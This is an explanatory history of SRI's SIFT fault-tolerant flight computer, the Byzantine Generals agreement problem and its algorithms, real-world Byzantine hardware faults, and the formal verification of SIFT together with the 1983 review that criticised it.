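# SRI's Computer Science Laboratory and provably reliable systems: SIFT, the Byzantine Generals and PVS

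## Why did NASA want an aircraft computer that could be proved reliable, and how did SIFT work?

The Computer Science Laboratory is part of SRI International, a nonprofit research institute in Menlo Park, California. According to Goldberg's *A History of Research in Fault Tolerant Computing at SRI International*, the laboratory began work in 1961 on fault tolerance, the ability of a system to keep giving correct results after some of its parts have failed. In the 1970s it designed SIFT (Software-Implemented Fault Tolerance), an experimental aircraft computer, for NASA. That project led its researchers to a general theory of how computers can agree when some of them send conflicting messages, a problem they later named the Byzantine Generals problem. In the 1990s the laboratory developed PVS, a system for writing precise descriptions of designs and proving things about them. SRI (2025) includes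 all three in its history of formal methods, the use of mathematical logic to describe and check computer systems. SRI's web page *Computer Science Laboratory* still describes the laboratory's subject as systems "beyond the scope of traditional testing or simulation".

### A target too strict to test

Airliners of the 1970s already used computers for navigation, flight control and other work, but their safety did not depend on them. If a computer failed, the crew could take over its job or do without it, perhaps by diverting to another airport. NASA's Aircraft Energy Efficiency Program was studying aircraft that could not fly safely without computers. Wensley, Lamport and colleagues explained in *SIFT* (1978) that these designs would save fuel by having much less natural stability, the tendency of an aircraft to settle back into steady flight after a disturbance. Computers would have to supply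 the missing stability through constant small corrections.

The project's final report, *Development and Analysis of the Software Implemented Fault-Tolerance (SIFT) Computer* (Goldberg, Green and colleagues, 1984), says the probability that the computer fails at its critical work during a ten-hour flight should be below 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. The Federal Aviation Administration's guideline asked only that a catastrophic failure be extremely unlikely, so the team arrived at a number by reading about the risks that society accepts and talking to NASA staff. The 1978 paper and *Design Study of Software-Implemented Fault-Tolerance (SIFT) Computer* (Wensley, Goldberg and colleagues, 1982), a report on work from 1975 and 1976, put the figure at 10⁻⁹ *per hour*, which is ten times looser.

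No test could confirm either number. A failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in ten hours is 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, or one failure in ten billion hours, which is about 1.1 million years. A thousand computers running at once would take more than a thousand years, on average, to produce a single failure. Engineers often shorten such tests by overloading the equipment, but nobody knew how to stress SIFT in a way that would raise its failure rate by a known factor. Deliberately injecting faults would help, but not enough. Goldberg and colleagues estimated that SIFT had to recover from several million faults for every system failure that the target allowed, and some of those faults would be combinations that no tester had thought of.

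The alternative was to measure how often the parts fail, which is feasible, and calculate how often the whole would. That calculation is accurate only if it models the machine correctly. If the programs that manage recovery contain a mistake, the real computer may fail in situations that the calculation counts as safe. Proof was meant to rule out such mistakes. A *specification* states precisely what a system must do. The one for SIFT's voting routine defined which value the routine must return and which errors it must record, but left the steps to the programmer. *Formal verification* is a mathematical proof that a model of a system, or its code, meets a specification. Rushby, in *Formal Specification and Verification for Critical Systems*, describes it as establishing consistency between one level of specification and another, and the SIFT team planned a series of such levels, from the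 reliability calculation down to the program. A *theorem prover* is a program that checks the steps of a proof and can find some of them itself.

### How SIFT worked

Even a well-made computer could not be reliable enough on its own. It needed several hundred integrated circuits, and a good circuit failed permanently about once in ten million hours, so the whole machine would fail at a rate of a few times 10⁻⁵ per hour, which was hundreds of thousands of times too high. SIFT therefore needed spare parts that could take over. Its designers chose to duplicate whole computers because duplicating smaller parts requires many extra components to compare and select among them, and those components fail too. Whole computers also let the team use standard machines, which they expected to be more reliable because the production methods were mature.

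The prototype had room for eight computers, made by the Bendix Corporation. Each had its own memory, clock and connection to the aircraft's sensors and controls. They shared only the communication network and a main power supply, which could survive two internal failures.

The hardware contributed to safety mainly through fault isolation, which kept a broken computer from disturbing a working one. In the machine as built, each computer broadcast its results to every other over dedicated links. (The 1978 paper describes an earlier design, in which computers fetched data from one another over shared wiring.) Each receiving computer kept a separate block of memory for each sender, so a faulty computer could put bad data only in the block reserved for it. Senders did not wait for acknowledgment, so a computer that had gone silent could not hold up the others.

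Programs did the rest. The team divided the flight-control work into tasks, such as damping the aircraft's side-to-side swing, and ran copies of each critical task on three or five computers. A fixed timetable divided time into subframes of 3.2 milliseconds, with 31 subframes making a frame of about a tenth of a second. The most frequent tasks ran once in every frame. Within a subframe, the work on each computer went as follows:

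1. The clock interrupts whatever task is running and starts the scheduler, a small program that follows the timetable.
2. The scheduler calls the voting routine, which compares the copies of each result that is due for use. Copies count as agreeing only if they match exactly. The routine passes on the majority value, or a preset default if there is no majority, and records an error against every computer that disagreed.
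3. The next task starts. It takes its inputs only from the voted values and keeps nothing from its previous run, so a bad number cannot linger in its private memory.
4. The task broadcasts its results to all the other computers, ready for a vote in a later subframe.

SIFT voted on the inputs to tasks rather than on every instruction, so its computers did not have to run in lockstep. Their clocks could differ by about 50 microseconds, whereas systems that compare every instruction need clocks that agree to within about 50 nanoseconds. Copies of a task could also run at slightly different moments, which made a brief electrical disturbance less likely to spoil all of them in the same way. The clocks still needed constant correction because each drifted by about one part in 100,000, enough to gain or lose 50 microseconds in five seconds.

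Voting hides a fault but does not remove it, so after a second or third fault the faulty computers could outvote the working ones. SIFT therefore used reconfiguration, removing the faulty computer and giving its tasks to the others. Each computer counted the errors it recorded against each of the others and broadcast a report once a count passed a threshold (two errors, in the first version). A task called the global executive collected these reports. It ordered a removal only when at least two computers reported the same third one, since a single report might come from a faulty computer. It also ignored whatever a suspect computer reported about itself.

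Like an ordinary task, the global executive ran as several copies, and each computer voted on their output before acting on it. A single faulty computer therefore could not expel a healthy one by issuing a false order. After a removal, each remaining computer switched to a timetable that the designers had prepared for that number of machines. The remaining computers ignored the expelled computer's results, even if it kept broadcasting.

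The programs that did all this were only about 800 lines long, and the team deliberately kept them simple. The 1978 design let urgent tasks interrupt others and moved work among computers as needs changed. The team worked out an operating system with those features, found it too complex to prove correct with the methods of the day, and used the fixed timetable instead. The timetable used the hardware less efficiently and made more work for application programmers, who had to construct the schedules and voting tables by hand.

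### Calculating the chance of failure

The team estimated reliability with a Markov model, which describes a system as a set of states and gives the rate of each move between them. In SIFT's model a state is three numbers, (h, d, f), where f is the number of computers that have failed, d is the number of those failures the system has detected, and h is the number it has handled by reconfiguration. A system with no failures is in state (0, 0, 0). One failure moves it to (0, 0, 1), detection to (0, 1, 1), and reconfiguration to (1, 1, 1), where it is ready for the next failure.

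The model's main calculation covers two ways for the system to fail. It can run out of spares, leaving fewer than two working computers, or another computer can fail while the system is still reconfiguring after an earlier failure. Counting every failure during reconfiguration as a system failure is pessimistic, since some would do no harm. The designers preferred this to the hard problem of making reconfiguration itself survive a further, undetected fault.

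An example calculation shows what each part of the design contributes. Suppose each computer fails at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, as Wensley and colleagues estimated in 1978 from component counts. The probability p that it fails during a ten-hour flight is then about 10⁻³.

| Arrangement | The system fails if | Calculation | Probability in ten hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One computer | it fails | p | 10⁻³ |
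| Three computers, voting | two fail | 3p² | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Five computers, voting only | three fail | 10p³ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Five computers, voting and instant reconfiguration | four fail | 5p⁴ | 5 × 10⁻¹² |
| Five computers, reconfiguration takes one second | a second fails within a second of the first | 5p × (4 × 10⁻⁴ ÷ 3,600) | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The multipliers 3, 10 and 5 in the middle rows count the different sets of computers that could fail. Five computers with voting alone miss the 1984 target by a factor of ten. Reconfiguration appears to beat the target by a factor of two hundred, but that figure ignores the time reconfiguration takes, which the last row includes. Any of the five computers may fail first, and any of the other four may then fail during the one second that reconfiguration takes.

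The project's own tables agree closely. The design study gives a failure probability of 3 × 10⁻⁶ for three computers and 5 × 10⁻¹² for five with instant reconfiguration. With a one-second delay, the figure is 5.67 × 10⁻¹⁰, which includes failures in the earlier design's shared wiring. Goldberg and colleagues give 5 × 10⁻¹² for running out of spares and 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the double failure.

The double failure is about a hundred times more likely than running out of spares because it takes two failures rather than four. It is rare only because the interval is short, and its probability grows in proportion to that interval. At ten seconds it would be about 6 × 10⁻⁹, well over the target. Adding computers would not help, because it creates more pairs that can fail close together. In the design study, with a ten-second delay, going from five computers to ten raises the chance of system failure from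 5.6 × 10⁻⁹ to 2.5 × 10⁻⁸.

This model treats every fault as permanent, so it leaves out a drawback of reacting quickly. The 1984 report adds a second model with transient faults, brief disturbances that leave the computer undamaged, and assumes that they are ten times as common as permanent ones. A system that reacts too quickly to transient faults will discard good computers. The report suggests that with five copies of the global executive, it is better to wait for as long as 200 milliseconds before treating a fault as permanent. With only three copies, the system cannot safely wait, and in this model it misses the target even on quite short flights. Little was known about how often transient faults occur, and the report describes its inputs as illustrative, noting that with a suitable choice of them "any reliability whatever could have been obtained from the model".

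All these figures also depend on the computers failing independently, since otherwise their failure probabilities could not simply be multiplied together. SIFT kept its computers electrically separate for this reason. The assumption has to hold very closely. Five computers together have about 5 × 10⁻³ failures per flight. If one in a million of those failures took down a second computer at the same moment, and the system then failed as it does in the model, that alone would add 5 × 10⁻⁹ to the probability of system failure, five times the whole allowance.

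The model also assumes that the software is correct. Every computer runs the same programs, so a programming mistake can produce the same wrong answer in every copy, and voting will not catch it. Wensley and colleagues knew of no satisfactory way to estimate the probability that a program is wrong, so they concluded that they had to prove SIFT's own software correct. The design did not protect against mistakes in the flight-control programs that would run on it, or against faulty sensors.

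Voting works only if the working computers run their copies of a task on identical inputs, but a sensor reading enters the system through a single computer. If that computer is faulty and sends different values to different machines, the system needs at least four computers for the working ones to agree on a value.

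## How many computers does it take to outvote one that sends conflicting messages?

Clocks are the simplest example of why three computers are not enough. A computer can correct its clock by comparing it with two others and adopting the median, the middle of the three values. If one clock is faulty but looks the same to every computer, this is safe, because the median is either the value of a good clock or lies between two good ones. Wensley and colleagues pointed out that the method can fail because a faulty clock may look different to different observers.

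Suppose clocks A and B both work, but A runs slightly fast, so its tick comes just before B's. Clock C is faulty. A detects C's tick just before its own, while B detects it just after its own. A badly degraded pulse from C could cause this, because no two detectors are exactly alike and they may register such a pulse at different times. The order is C, A, B according to A, and A, B, C according to B. Each clock is in the middle of its own order, so neither makes a correction, and the two good clocks drift apart until the system fails. SIFT's clocks, drifting in opposite directions, could exceed their permitted difference in two and a half seconds.

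SIFT had the same problem with sensor readings and the results of diagnostic tests. In *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980), Pease, Shostak and Lamport admitted that the early design had "naively assumed" that simple majority votes would handle all three. They called the missing property interactive consistency. It requires all the working computers to arrive at the same list of values, with one entry for each computer. The entry for a working computer must be the value it really holds, while the entry for a faulty one can be any value they agree on. The working computers don't have to identify the faulty one.

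### Why three generals cannot agree

Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, recast the problem as a story. Several divisions of the Byzantine army surround a city. Their generals can communicate only by messenger, and some of them may be traitors. One general, the commander, sends an order to the others, his lieutenants, and a solution must meet two conditions:

- **IC1:** All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
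- **IC2:** If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sent.

Either condition is easy to meet alone, but meeting both is difficult. Lieutenants can satisfy IC1 by always retreating, or IC2 by doing whatever the commander tells them.

In an aircraft, the commander is the unit that supplies a sensor reading, the lieutenants are the computers that use it, and the traitors are whichever of these are faulty. To share a full list of values, the computers repeat the procedure with each of them as commander in turn. The computers can agree on a wrong reading, so an important measurement still needs several sensors. Designers cannot avoid the problem by connecting every computer to the same wire, because some may read a weak signal as 0 and others as 1.

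With three generals and one traitor, no procedure works. Consider two scenes:

1. The commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack. Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. IC2 requires Lieutenant 1 to attack.
2. The commander is the traitor. He orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat. Lieutenant 2 truthfully tells Lieutenant 1 that his order was to retreat.

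Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both scenes, so he must attack in both. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must retreat, because he cannot rule out that a loyal commander ordered a retreat and Lieutenant 1 is lying about it. In the second scene, one loyal lieutenant therefore attacks while the other retreats, which violates IC1.

Further discussion between the lieutenants does not help. The 1980 proof allows any number of rounds of messages. It constructs a case in which each of the two working computers receives exactly the messages it would have received in some other case, where a different computer was faulty. Lamport and colleagues recommended that rigorous version because they had seen equally plausible informal "proofs" of false results about such algorithms. A published proof about clock synchronization did later turn out to contain errors.

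The result extends to larger groups by a simulation argument. Suppose somebody had a procedure that let six generals cope with two traitors. Three generals could then use it by each playing the parts of two of the six. If one of the three were a traitor, at most two of the six parts would be in traitorous hands, which the procedure can handle by assumption. The three would reach agreement, and that is impossible, so the procedure for six cannot exist. The same argument rules out any group of 3m or fewer generals with m traitors, for every m, so coping with m traitors takes at least 3m + 1 generals. (A group of two is a trivial exception, since a single lieutenant has nobody to disagree with.)

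Clocks only have to agree approximately, but this is no easier than exact agreement. To show this, Lamport and colleagues supposed that three generals, one a traitor, had a procedure for agreeing on a time of attack to within ten minutes. The commander could use it to send an ordinary order, with 1:00 meaning "attack" and 2:00 meaning "retreat". A lieutenant who settles on 1:10 or earlier attacks, and one who settles on 1:50 or later retreats. Anyone in between copies the other lieutenant's decision, or retreats if the other is undecided too. Two loyal lieutenants are never more than ten minutes apart, so one cannot choose to attack while the other chooses to retreat. The procedure would therefore let three generals solve the original problem, which is impossible.

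### How four generals can

The procedure that works with 3m + 1 generals uses what Lamport and colleagues called oral messages, which means that a traitor can say anything at all. It rests on three assumptions about the messengers:

- **A1:** They deliver every message correctly.
- **A2:** The receiver of a message knows who sent it.
- **A3:** A receiver can tell when a message is missing.

A1 and A2 prevent a traitor from interfering with messages between two other generals, and A3 prevents him from blocking a decision by staying silent. In a computer system, fixed lines between machines can satisfy A2. A broken line counts as a fault in one of the computers it connects. A3 requires a deadline for each message, which is useful only if the computers' clocks roughly agree. Keeping the clocks synchronized despite faults is as hard as the generals' problem, so designers cannot simply assume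 A3.

The algorithm, OM(m), is defined in terms of smaller versions of itself. In OM(0), the commander sends his order and each lieutenant uses what he receives, or "retreat" if he receives nothing. For larger m:

1. The commander sends his order to every lieutenant.
2. Each lieutenant passes on what he received to all the other lieutenants, acting as commander in OM(m − 1).
3. Each lieutenant takes the majority of the order he received directly and the versions he obtained from the others. If there is no majority, he retreats.

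Four generals, one of them a traitor, need OM(1). In the first case, Lieutenant 3 is the traitor and the loyal commander orders an attack. Lieutenants 1 and 2 each receive "attack" from the commander and from each other. Those two messages out of three form a majority whatever Lieutenant 3 sends, so both lieutenants obey the commander.

Now suppose the commander is the traitor. He tells Lieutenants 1 and 3 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat. All three lieutenants are loyal and truthfully report their orders to one another, so each has two votes for "attack" and one for "retreat", and all of them attack. If the commander had sent different orders, they might have retreated, but all three would still have done the same thing.

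The proof for larger groups is by induction, which means assuming that OM(m − 1) works and showing that OM(m) must too. If the commander is a traitor, at most m − 1 of the lieutenants are. There are at least 3m lieutenants, more than enough for OM(m − 1), so the loyal ones agree on the value each lieutenant sends in step 2. They therefore hold the same set of values and reach the same decision.

A loyal commander is the harder case for the proof, because all m traitors may then be among the lieutenants, one more than OM(m − 1) can fully handle. Lamport and colleagues therefore first proved a narrower result, that OM(m) satisfies IC2 with up to k traitors if there are more than 2k + m generals. This ensures that whatever a loyal lieutenant passes on in step 2 reaches the other loyal lieutenants intact. Most of the lieutenants are loyal, so the commander's order wins the vote.

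For the clocks, Wensley and colleagues described a four-computer procedure that starts with the same two-round exchange. Each computer then discards any reading that is not close to at least two others and takes the median of the rest. The working computers all hold the same list, so they calculate the same median, and a faulty clock cannot defeat them by sending conflicting readings, as it could with three clocks.

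The number of messages rises quickly with the number of traitors. To deliver a single order, four generals need 3 messages in the first round and 6 in the second, or 9 in all, while seven generals, the minimum for two traitors, need 6 + 30 + 120 = 156. If each of four computers has a value to share, they must run the procedure four times and send 36 messages. Combining messages reduces the count, but not the number of rounds. Lamport and colleagues cited a result by Fischer and Lynch that any solution for m traitors must allow for m + 1 rounds.

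### What signatures change

Three generals fail because Lieutenant 1 cannot tell whether Lieutenant 2 is misquoting the commander. Signatures remove that doubt. The signed-message algorithm, SM(m), adds an assumption, A4, that nobody can forge a loyal general's signature or alter what he signed without detection, and that anyone can check a signature. It works as follows:

1. The commander signs his order and sends it to every lieutenant.
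2. A lieutenant who receives a properly signed order that is new to him records it. Unless m lieutenants have already signed it, he adds his own signature and sends it to everyone who has not.
3. When no more messages can arrive, each lieutenant applies the same rule to the orders he has recorded. If there is only one, he obeys it. If there are none he retreats, and if there are several he follows a rule fixed in advance, which might also be to retreat.

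In the first of the two scenes, the traitorous lieutenant can no longer invent a "retreat" order, because he cannot forge the commander's signature. In the second, the lieutenants exchange the orders they received, and both then have two conflicting orders signed by the commander. This tells them that the commander is a traitor, and they reach the same decision because they apply the same rule to the same pair of orders.

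A traitor could still hold back an order and show it to just one lieutenant at the last moment. But by then the order must carry the signatures of m lieutenants. The commander is a traitor in this case, so at least one of those m lieutenants is loyal, and he sent the order to everyone when he first received it.

"The Byzantine Generals Problem" (1982) says that this algorithm works for any number of traitors. Lamport's note on the 1980 paper gives what looks like a stricter requirement, 2m + 1 processors for m faults. That many are needed if the computers vote on their results after agreeing on their inputs, because the working computers must then be a majority. Signatures can ensure that two working computers out of five use the same input, and so produce the same output. But if the aircraft's controls follow the majority of the outputs, the three faulty computers can outvote them.

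| Faulty computers (m) | Computers needed with oral messages (3m + 1) | Oral messages to deliver one order | Computers needed with signatures and a vote on results (2m + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| 2 | 7 | 156 | 5 |
| 3 | 10 | 3,609 | 7 |

Signatures can be simple to compute if they only have to guard against random malfunction. Lamport and colleagues suggested treating each message as a number, multiplying it by a secret odd number and keeping the remainder after division by some power of two. With 16 as the power of two and 3 as the secret number, the signature of message 5 is 15. The receiver checks it by multiplying by 11, which undoes the multiplication by 3. The result is 165, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 16, matching the message. A real system would use a much larger power of two. With 2³², a computer malfunctioning at random has about one chance in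 four billion of producing the right signature for a given message.

This would not stop a human forger, who could work out 3 from 11. Lamport complained that most engineers thought only of that kind of forger. They ruled out signed messages because true digital signatures take a lot of computing, and built systems with 3m + 1 processors where 2m + 1 would have been enough.

The thresholds also affect SIFT's reliability estimate, which assumed that five computers with reconfiguration could survive three failures. After SIFT removes two failed computers, only three remain, and without signatures they have no guaranteed defense against a third fault that sends conflicting values. At the failure rate the team used, three or more of the five computers fail in about one in 10⁸ ten-hour flights. If the third failure always sent conflicting values and brought the system down, these failures alone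 would use up the 1978 allowance of 10⁻⁹ per hour and exceed the stricter 1984 target of 10⁻⁹ per flight by a factor of ten.

### Who found what

Lamport says he often gets unfair credit for inventing the problem. According to his note, the people working on SIFT had formulated it before he came to SRI. He had found such faults independently, but their statement of the problem was simpler and more elegant than his. Robert Shostak found the four-processor solution and the general impossibility result. Marshall Pease found the solution for any number of faults, which Lamport calls "a remarkable tour de force". Lamport contributed the idea of using signatures and wrote the first draft of the 1980 paper, but Shostak disliked the draft so much that he rewrote it completely. The paper won the 2005 Edsger W. Dijkstra Prize in Distributed Computing.

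The generals were Lamport's idea too. In his note on the 1982 paper, he says that a well-known puzzle about dining philosophers had received more attention than he thought it deserved, and he concluded that a problem needs a story to attract attention. He first made the generals Albanian, because Albania was then so closed that he expected no Albanians to object. Jack Goldberg, the head of the laboratory, pointed out that there were Albanians elsewhere. Lamport says the paper's main purpose was to give the problem its new name, though it also contained a simpler description of Pease's algorithm.

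### Can a broken part behave like a traitor?

In *The real Byzantine Generals*, Driscoll, Hall and colleagues (2004) set out to dispel a common belief that the Byzantine Generals problem was a myth, and suggested that the human characters in earlier papers might be responsible for that belief. Circuits have no motives, so a fault that presents different symptoms to different observers can seem too malicious to be real.

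Wensley and his colleagues on the SIFT team had answered this objection in 1978 by arguing that a system with such a strict target could exclude a kind of failure only if they could prove it sufficiently improbable. Driscoll, an engineer at Honeywell, explains in *Murphy Was an Optimist* why a designer's never having seen a fault is poor evidence that it is rare enough. By his estimate, a designer halfway through a career has spent less than 5,000 hours with real systems, while the requirements concern failures that should happen less than once in ten million to a billion hours.

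A computer can send conflicting messages without being malicious. *Byzantine Fault Tolerance, from Theory to Reality* (Driscoll, Hall and colleagues, 2003) defined a Byzantine fault as one that shows different symptoms to different observers. A digital signal is a voltage, and a damaged part can produce a voltage halfway between the levels for 0 and 1. Each receiver has a slightly different threshold, depending on its manufacture, temperature and power supply, so one can read a 1 while its neighbor reads a 0.

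This happened on the Space Shuttle on 13 May 2008, as technicians loaded fuel for mission STS-124. One of the four main computers disagreed with the other three, and three seconds later a second disagreed with all the rest. During troubleshooting, the last two split as well. NASA's *System Agreement Failures* traces the disagreements to a cracked diode in a unit that sent data to all four computers, none of which was faulty. As the crack widened, the signal weakened, and the computers lost parts of it one after another, the least sensitive first. NASA concludes that four computers were enough to tolerate the fault, but the Shuttle's fault-handling programs had not been designed correctly for it. Some 25 years before NASA wrote its account, a technician in a laboratory had split the computers two against two by fitting the wrong resistors to a Shuttle data line.

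An experiment on TTP/C, a data network developed for cars and also used in aerospace, produced a fault much like that of the three clocks. Experimenters bombarded a controller chip with heavy ions, and in several of many thousands of runs the damaged chip sent messages slightly too early or too late. Chips with fast clocks accepted an early message while those with slower clocks rejected it, and the network split into two groups that stopped communicating with each other. Later versions of the chip added protection. Conflicting faults have also affected aircraft in service. The 2003 paper recounts a series of incidents in the digital controls of a major airliner type that almost led to its grounding, according to a synopsis by RVS, a computer-safety group in Bielefeld.

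These cases refute the claim that such faults cannot happen, but they don't show how often the faults occur. The ion experiment deliberately exposed a chip to far more damage than it would normally meet, and the others are individual incidents. The cases also show a danger in reconfiguration. Driscoll warns that a Byzantine fault can lead healthy computers to vote one another out, and adding more computers does not help when that happens.

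Aircraft makers learned of the problem unevenly. Lamport reports a 1997 email from John Morgan, a former Boeing employee who had come across the SRI work in 1986. Morgan said that, as a result, the designers of Boeing's passenger planes took account of such faults. He said the people working on its military aircraft and on the space station in the late 1980s and early 1990s did not understand the problem, and neither did those at McDonnell-Douglas. This is one man's recollection, and Lamport says he has no idea what Airbus knew.

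### Databases and blockchains

Outside aviation, the theory found its widest use in systems where an attacker may control some of the computers. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) applied it to services that run on several servers, each with its own copy of the data. The copies stay identical if the servers carry out the same requests in the same order, so the servers must agree on that order. Castro and Liskov expected malicious attacks and software errors to make such protection more important. They wrote that earlier algorithms either were too slow or assumed a synchronous system, one with known limits on delay. SIFT could enforce such limits with its fixed timetable and dedicated links, but an attacker on the internet can delay messages. Signatures must also withstand deliberate forgery, so multiplying by a secret number is no longer enough.

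Amiri, Agrawal and colleagues report in *Distributed Transaction Processing in Untrusted Environments* that these protocols have recently been used extensively to order transactions in databases whose machines do not trust one another. The protocols are much less common within a single organization. According to *Byzantine Failure*, a page from the TiKV database project, most systems for private networks, including Kafka, etcd and TiKV, do not tolerate Byzantine faults.

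Blockchains are shared records of transactions that no single party controls. Counting traitors on them means little if one person can pose as thousands of participants. Bitcoin therefore requires participants to use computing power to add to the record. This makes rewriting past entries very expensive, but it does not guarantee agreement in the sense of the 1982 paper. Many later blockchains, such as Algorand, use Byzantine agreement protocols to settle each new set of transactions.

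## What was proved about SIFT, and what did the finished machine and later checks show?

SIFT's reliability calculation models the machine's state as three numbers: how many computers have failed, how many of those failures the system has detected, and how many it has handled. The result holds only if the real machine moves between states as modeled and works correctly in the states classed as safe, so SRI set out to prove both.

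### A chain of models

In 1978 Wensley and colleagues planned a series of increasingly detailed models of SIFT and a proof that each was a refinement of the one before. A detailed model refines a simpler one if each of its steps either matches a step of the simpler model or leaves the simpler model's state unchanged. The proof needs a refinement mapping, a rule that assigns a state of the simpler model to every state of the detailed one. For instance, when a computer stores an incoming message, the detailed state changes but the three numbers in the simpler model do not. When the working computers drop a faulty one, the number of failures handled by reconfiguration rises by one.

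The goal was to prove that if the system has stayed in safe states, every working computer gives the correct output for its critical tasks. A state is safe if enough working computers are running each task to outvote the faulty ones. The theorem contains no probabilities. The reliability calculation gives the probability that SIFT leaves the safe states during a flight, and the theorem covers its behavior until then.

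The later mechanical proof, whose steps a computer program checked, used five levels. Moser, Melliar-Smith and Schwartz (1987), in *Design Verification of SIFT*, describe them from the top down:

| Level | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Input/output | Each task applies the right function to its inputs and delivers the result in time. There are no separate computers. |
| Replication | Several computers run copies of each task and vote on the results, with a single shared clock. |
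| Activity | Each computer has its own clock, timetable and message buffers. |
| PrePost | Conditions that must hold before and after each operation on one computer. |
| Pascal | The program. |

Each level above the program is a set of axioms, statements taken as true at that level. The top level has only eight, so that a flight-control engineer could read and judge them, while the Activity level has about 40. In this version, the team mapped each level to the one below by defining its terms in the lower level's terms. For example, a computer at the Replication level has a voted value for each task, which at the Activity level becomes the contents of a particular part of the computer's memory after a scheduled vote. The team then proved every translated axiom from the lower level's axioms, so anything proved at the top also holds at the bottom.

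Connecting the Replication and Activity levels was difficult because the computers' clocks differ slightly. The team had to show that a result always reaches the other computers before they vote on it, and that no other message overwrites it in the meantime. SIFT's fixed timetable made this proof feasible because it never schedules a vote in the same subframe as the broadcast of the result. After proving this, the team could treat each task or vote as one uninterrupted step and verify the Pascal code as if it ran on a single computer.

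### What the proof left out

The team first wrote specifications in SPECIAL, a language from SRI's earlier work on secure operating systems. SPECIAL required complete definitions, which did not suit a brief statement of requirements, and the method built around it could not fully describe computers running at the same time. The team then tried a theorem prover by Robert Boyer and J Moore. It searched for proofs automatically, but people had to supply intermediate results, or lemmas, that suited its search, and most users did not know the prover well enough to choose suitable ones. Boyer and Moore also wrote a formal definition of SIFT's Bendix processor, hoping to verify some of its machine code. The definition exposed inconsistencies in the informal description, but it filled the prover's entire memory.

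The proof that got furthest used STP, a prover by Robert Shostak, Richard Schwartz and Michael Melliar-Smith that relied more on human guidance. They started it late in the project. SRI's own summary, printed in NASA's *Peer Review of a Formal Verification/Design Proof Methodology* (1985), says the STP proof showed that SIFT in a safe state runs its scheduled tasks, gives them correct inputs and masks the errors of faulty computers. It left out a good deal:

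- It did not cover reconfiguration or connect the design to the reliability model.
- It did not cover the procedure for sharing sensor readings, and it assumed that the clocks stayed synchronized, citing a proof done by hand.
- The Pascal code was a cleaned-up version, not the program running on the machine. About a fifth of that program was in assembly language, which the team never verified.
- The team assumed that the Pascal compiler and the hardware worked correctly, and that every task and vote finished in its allotted time.
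- Failure rates had to come from measurement.

The omission of reconfiguration weakens the reliability estimate most. In SIFT's model, the most likely cause of system failure is a second fault during reconfiguration, so the estimate depends on reconfiguration being both correct and fast. The team originally wanted to use the reliability model as the top-level requirement, but gave up when it realized that it could prove nothing about failure rates or about how long a fault takes to produce an error that the voters can detect.

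Moser and colleagues redid the proof with a newer SRI system, Enhanced HDM (EHDM), the predecessor of PVS. They added specifications for the moves between states that the reliability model assumes, and proved that the more detailed design satisfied them. People still had to check the rates of those moves. The computer could not hold the whole specification, so the team split it into pieces and could not produce the overall record showing that every proof was complete.

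### The 1983 review

NASA had already asked outsiders to judge the work. In July 1983, about 20 researchers and system developers met for two days at the Georgia Institute of Technology. NASA chose known advocates and skeptics of formal verification. The skeptics included Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton, who had argued in 1979, with Alan Perlis, that verification substitutes a mechanical process for the "social process" by which people scrutinize proofs. Moore also attended, although he had worked on the SIFT proof. The reviewers commented in writing on a list of 15 issues, and SRI gave a written response to each.

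The reviewers spent much of the meeting trying to establish what SRI had actually done. An SRI paper of 1982 said that the proof was complete "all the way from the most abstract specification to the PASCAL program". The paper acknowledged that the proof of reconfiguration was unfinished, but several reviewers realized at the meeting that much of what they had thought finished was not. They agreed that SRI's claims were "strongly misleading", though often because of omissions rather than false statements. Seven months later, the summary of results in SRI's final report conceded that the project had not fully met its goals for the proof. The summary still described an automatic proof reaching down to detailed Pascal code, without mentioning that the machine ran different code.

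The review also raised technical objections. SRI had argued that people could check a short top-level specification by reading it, but the panel of experts needed a day and a half to understand this one. Reviewers showed that three of SRI's axioms for ordinary mathematical ideas, such as the remainder after division, were inconsistent or did not mean what SRI intended. Inconsistency can be serious because any statement can be proved from axioms that contradict one another. One reviewer thought the inconsistency had no direct bearing on work at such an early stage.

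Others objected that SRI had never defined what counted as a valid mapping between levels. José Meseguer of SRI supplied a definition after the meeting, and applying it revealed another gap. The top-level specification did not limit which tasks could run when, so it implied that SIFT could run all of them at once.

SRI replied that the project was meant to advance verification, not to certify SIFT. It said that even a finished proof could establish only properties of a mathematical model, not the reliability of a physical machine, so testing remained essential. SRI defended mechanical checking by saying that it had found a great many minor errors in its own specifications and would no longer trust a proof checked only by people.

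SRI also reported that verification, by hand and by machine, had exposed four design faults. All four weakened fault tolerance in special circumstances, and SRI could not think of a test that would have revealed them. NASA agreed that the work had uncovered several design flaws and led to important changes. Moser and colleagues later described two of the faults. The design relied on three clocks instead of four, and SIFT did not refresh the default results of tasks that were not scheduled to run, so errors from brief disturbances could build up in those results. The team found the clock problem while writing early specifications, so at least one of the four faults was found without a theorem prover.

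The panel admitted that it had never properly reached the wider question of what formal methods could contribute. The reviewers disagreed sharply. One saw no real alternative to formal verification for this level of reliability, while another warned that a verified system might inspire too much confidence, like an "unsinkable" ship with too few lifeboats.

### Getting the machine to work

Midway through SIFT's construction, SRI discovered that requests for data over the shared wiring could occasionally delay one another for a very long time. Allowing for the worst case would have slowed communication too much, so Bendix rebuilt the network with dedicated links.

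The team next had trouble making the hardware and software work together. SRI's research computer could not realistically simulate several machines running on separate clocks, so the team had to assemble and debug the full software on SIFT itself. Subtle hardware faults that Bendix had not caught made software errors hard to identify, and SIFT had few facilities for debugging. After the team had struggled for a long time, NASA recommended forming a "Tiger Team". It brought together SRI staff, two of the Bendix designers and John Wensley, who had conceived SIFT and since moved to another company. Goldberg and colleagues report that the Tiger Team solved the evident problems and had all the intended fault-tolerance functions working in five weeks.

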